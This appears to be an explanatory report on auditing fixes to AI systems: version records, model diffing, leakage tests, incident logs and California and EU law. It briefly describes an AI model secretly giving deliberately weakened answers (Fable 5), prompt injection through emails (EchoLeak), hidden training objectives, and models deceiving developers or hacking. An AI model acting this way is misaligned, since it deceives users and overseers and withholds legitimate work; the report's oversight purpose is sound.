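A published prompt may also differ from the one in use. xAI puts Grok's prompts on GitHub, but the text it blamed for the antisemitic posts of July 2025 was missing from the published history. Willison recommended that xAI publish its prompts automatically instead of manually. Customers who use GPT-5 through OpenAI's API also can't see the whole prompt. They can read the part they wrote, but Willison found that OpenAI adds hidden text, including at least the current date.

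Even a complete and current prompt doesn't show whether the model follows it, especially when the prompt or the conversation is long. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) had to allow for this when they prompted a model to adopt different personas. They chose 36 concrete personas from a set of 135 because some don't reliably show up in free text. An auditor therefore needs both the prompt line added as a fix and test results with and without it.

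### What to record about weights

A developer can't make altered weights readable, but it can record how it produced them. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend a change log for every model version, covering the training data, feedback and learning methods, and any changes to the surrounding software. For a fix, a useful entry would include:

- Identifiers for the old and new versions, ideally with a content hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if any weight does.
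- The training examples, where they came from and what the developer filtered out.
- The rewards and how much each one counted.
- Test results for both versions on the same cases.

A developer that kept only the finished weights could not have traced the goblins to a reward, as OpenAI did.

Outsiders can rarely connect such records to the model they are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine AI companies' public documents and programming interfaces. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, and seven published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, though some of its figures came from other internal versions. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the system answering their requests was the one in the safety report. One person did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence.

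This gap is technically avoidable. Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps old versions available. By contrast, DeepSeek kept the identifier "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months.

Even a dated identifier may not guarantee the same behaviour. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to decide how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name, pronouns and university. A year later, Facchini sent the same prompts to the same dated version, with 5,400 requests each time. The overall pattern of bias had changed by more than chance would readily explain ($p=0.005$). The advantage of founders from elite universities, for instance, fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. But no single effect remained significant after the strictest statistical correction, and the data don't show what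 caused the change. Facchini also didn't log the version name returned with each reply in the 2025 run, so the shop should log it from the start.

### Comparing two versions

When the records are sparse, an outsider can compare how the old and new versions behave. Researchers call this model diffing, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens it to how programmers review changes between versions of their code.

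The simplest method needs only the models' replies. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 prompts from real users to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A language model described the differences between each pair of replies, and software grouped similar descriptions. The comparison revealed changes that Google had not documented. The preview version used tables in 13.9% of replies, compared with 0.7% for the other version, and mathematical notation in 11.1%, compared with 5.2%.

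The same method failed to detect that another model had been trained to assume its users were women, because the assumption never appeared explicitly in the model's replies.

Pope and colleagues used a stricter procedure to look for side effects of ten knowledge edits to Llama 3 8B. One model compared pairs of replies from the original and edited versions and described a difference. Another model used that description to identify which version had written new replies, and the researchers kept only descriptions that led to better accuracy than chance. The edited model's replies repeatedly brought up Belarus, Albania and the USSR, probably because of facts in the edits, such as one about Albania's capital. They also more often endorsed dominance and justified harm or deception. A standard test based on yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change.

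The choice of prompts affects what such a comparison finds. When Pope and colleagues examined a model trained to forget Harry Potter, prompts about personality revealed no differences, but prompts that asked for factual completions showed that the model had become vaguer and less accurate.

*AuditBench* (2026) used a comparison to check a repair. A bug in the training data had made some models invent user turns, so the researchers fixed the bug and retrained the models. The comparison showed no further invented turns. It did show that the retrained models sometimes made up facts or went off topic, even though they had kept 95.4% of the original model's performance on instruction-following tests.

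An auditor who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token can look for changes that don't appear in the text it generates. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that finds the tokens whose scores changed most between two versions of a model. The method identified hidden training objectives in cases where an earlier method had failed, even when it was run on text unrelated to those objectives. Most customers of commercial models don't get the full set of probabilities.

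These methods look for changes of any kind. A developer can also state in advance which behaviour a fix may change, then test whether anything else did. In the method of Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, the developer defines a set of inputs $E$, such as questions about sale goods, and publishes a hash of the definition before training. The hash lets others check later that nobody redrew the set to suit the results. If $d_0(x)$ and $d_1(x)$ are the old and new models' decisions on input $x$, the leakage is

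$$\lambda = P\big(d_1(x)\neq d_0(x)\mid x\notin E\big)$$

This is the share of decisions outside the declared set that changed. The shop could measure it on ordinary traffic, because the measurement doesn't require knowing the right answers.

Usama and Qadir found that narrow training often had wide effects. When they trained adapters for a subject or a policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were inside the declared set. One medical update changed 9.9% of the decisions outside medicine but raised accuracy there by only 1.1 percentage points, because nearly as many right answers became wrong as wrong answers became right.

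Also training the new model to reproduce the old model's decisions on ordinary prompts sharply reduced leakage. A few hundred to a few thousand unlabelled requests were then enough to certify that the leakage was at most 5%. On one of two models, this added training reversed part of a small gain in medical accuracy.

The certificates work for decisions but not for conversation. Processing requests in different groups changed the substance of 11% to 21% of the open-ended replies even when the model was unchanged, so no update could pass. The shop could certify its assistant's decisions on returns but not that its wording stays the same.

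These comparisons require both versions, and companies often retire the old one. Of the four models Facchini tested in 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available through the same route and under the same name a year later. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. A developer that wants outsiders to check a fix should keep the old version available for a while and permit the comparison.

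### The hidden safeguards in Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards for AI development were invisible to users, unlike those for cybersecurity and biology. If the AI development safeguards detected a request about cutting-edge work, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weakened answer. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, which describes its safety testing. Anthropic estimated that the restrictions would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

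Researchers and developers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the approach "anti-science". The next day, Anthropic said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible.

Careful readers of the system card could learn that the safeguard existed, but a user who got a weak answer still could not tell whether the safeguard had interfered, the question was too hard or the model had made an ordinary mistake. A researcher measuring Fable 5's ability to do AI research would have had the same problem. Secrecy makes it harder for people to learn which wordings get past a safeguard, but it also prevents honest users from reporting false positives, because they don't know they have encountered one.

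Anthropic was more open about its cybersecurity classifier and published a list of blocked and allowed uses. It says the list describes intended behaviour, which may change, so outsiders still have to test what the classifier actually blocks.

### Logs for an investigator

Incidents involving agents need more records than a wrong answer in a chat, because the cause may be in an email, a tool or the software connecting them. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into three groups: how the developer built the system, the circumstances in which it ran, and errors in how the agent handled a task. If an email persuaded the shop's assistant to attempt a refund, an investigator would need these logs:

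| Question | What the shop must have kept |
|---|---|
| What did the model receive? | The system prompt, the user's request, the retrieved notes and the whole email |
| What did it do? | Its replies, its function calls and any written reasoning |
| Did another safeguard fail? | The inputs and outputs of each filter and guard |
| Which system was running? | Versions of the model and software, settings, times and the change log |
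| What could the tools do? | Their permissions, errors and state before and after the call |

The written reasoning can show that the model treated the instruction as the owner's, but it does not always accurately describe how the model arrived at its action.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to illustrate why a fix needs to be open to inspection. Hidden instructions in an email could lead Copilot to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public advisories omit the logs and the details of the defences. Outsiders therefore can't determine exactly why the attack worked or how much risk remains.

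Full logs contain private information, so the researchers suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and keeping the rest for investigators who need it. In 2025 Anthropic kept logs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. A short retention period protects privacy, but if an incident comes to light after two months, the logs needed to investigate it may be gone. Anthropic could search its old transcripts for further cybersecurity incidents only because it had kept them.

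### A record for the lamp fix

The shop can put everything an inspector needs to know about its prompt patch on one page. All the details here are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Incident | October 12, 2026: the assistant agreed to take back a lamp bought in a sale 20 days earlier. Conversation log attached. |
| Cause | The prompt gave 30 days for all returns and never mentioned the 14-day rule for sale goods. |
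| Layer changed | System prompt, version 17 to 18. No change to the model, help pages or guard. |
| Exact change | Replaced "Returns are accepted within 30 days" with "If the customer bought the item in a sale, the return period is 14 days. For full-price items, it is 30 days." |
| Model | Fixed version, with its full identifier. Every reply is logged with the version name the AI company returns. |
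| Test on the original case | Wrong in 27 of 60 runs before, 0 of 60 after |
| Test on new sale questions | 148 of 400 wrong before, 20 of 400 after |
| Test on full-price questions | 1 of 300 wrong before, 3 of 300 after |
| Known costs | 5% of new sale questions still get a wrong answer. Errors on full-price goods may have risen slightly. |
| Owner | The returns manager for the rule, the web developer for the prompt |
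| Released | October 14 to a tenth of customers, October 21 to all |
| Expiry date | January 31, 2027, or sooner if the model or returns policy changes. Rerun the tests with and without the new wording, then renew or replace it. |
| Means of reversal | Restore prompt version 17, which takes five minutes. Staff must then answer sale-return questions themselves, because the old error will come back. |

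Somebody else can repeat the tests if they know the exact change and the model version. The expiry date prevents the shop from keeping the patch indefinitely without checking whether it still helps.

The record of a weight update would need the same fields, with the training data, rewards and content hashes instead of the old and new wording. For a retrained classifier, the shop could leave the attack examples out of the public version and give the full record to an auditor.

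### What the law requires

Legal duties mostly concern powerful models and serious harm, so few of the fixes described here would require a report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The shop has no duties under it.

Those developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers matters including the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law sets no threshold for a substantial modification, but these larger developers must explain in a published safety framework how they decide what counts as one. Retraining therefore triggers a report only if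 it is substantial, and a changed prompt probably doesn't trigger one. Another California law, summarised at the start of the bill, requires developers to document training data when they release a substantial modification of a generative AI system. That could apply to retraining, but a prompt change adds no training data.

SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the definition requires actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The flattery and goblin incidents are well outside this definition.

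California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the hack by OpenAI's models (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). OpenAI had opposed the law, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Even when an incident must be reported, outsiders might learn little about the fix, because the required report contains a short description but no account of the correction, and the law exempts it from public records requests. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on incident reporting for frontier models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

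The EU AI Act requires documentation of general-purpose models, including their training, components, test results and safeguards. Ezell and colleagues explain that providers whose systems pose systemic risk must also report serious incidents. A 2025 draft of the Act's code of practice asked for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, which would be much more useful to someone checking a fix than California's short description. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* says the EU's 2026 revision of the Act delays some requirements and simplifies others for smaller organisations, while the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) says it keeps the main provisions.

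In the EU, as in California, the duties depend on how large a change is. Abraham and Bucknall report that the EU's guidance uses computing power to help judge whether a modification is substantial. The guidance mainly concerns fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the surrounding system. A large retraining may therefore create new duties, while a prompt patch or a retrieved note probably won't by itself. High-risk systems must pass an assessment, but Usama and Qadir note that the Act doesn't require a new one for learned changes that the original assessment already covered.

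Current law tends not to cover changes to prompts, classifiers, retrieval and tools. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring developers to disclose these changes within a fixed period, and to repeat the full safety evaluation only if the model's abilities or refusals changed substantially. Under this rule, xAI would have had to disclose that outdated instructions had returned to Grok's prompt.
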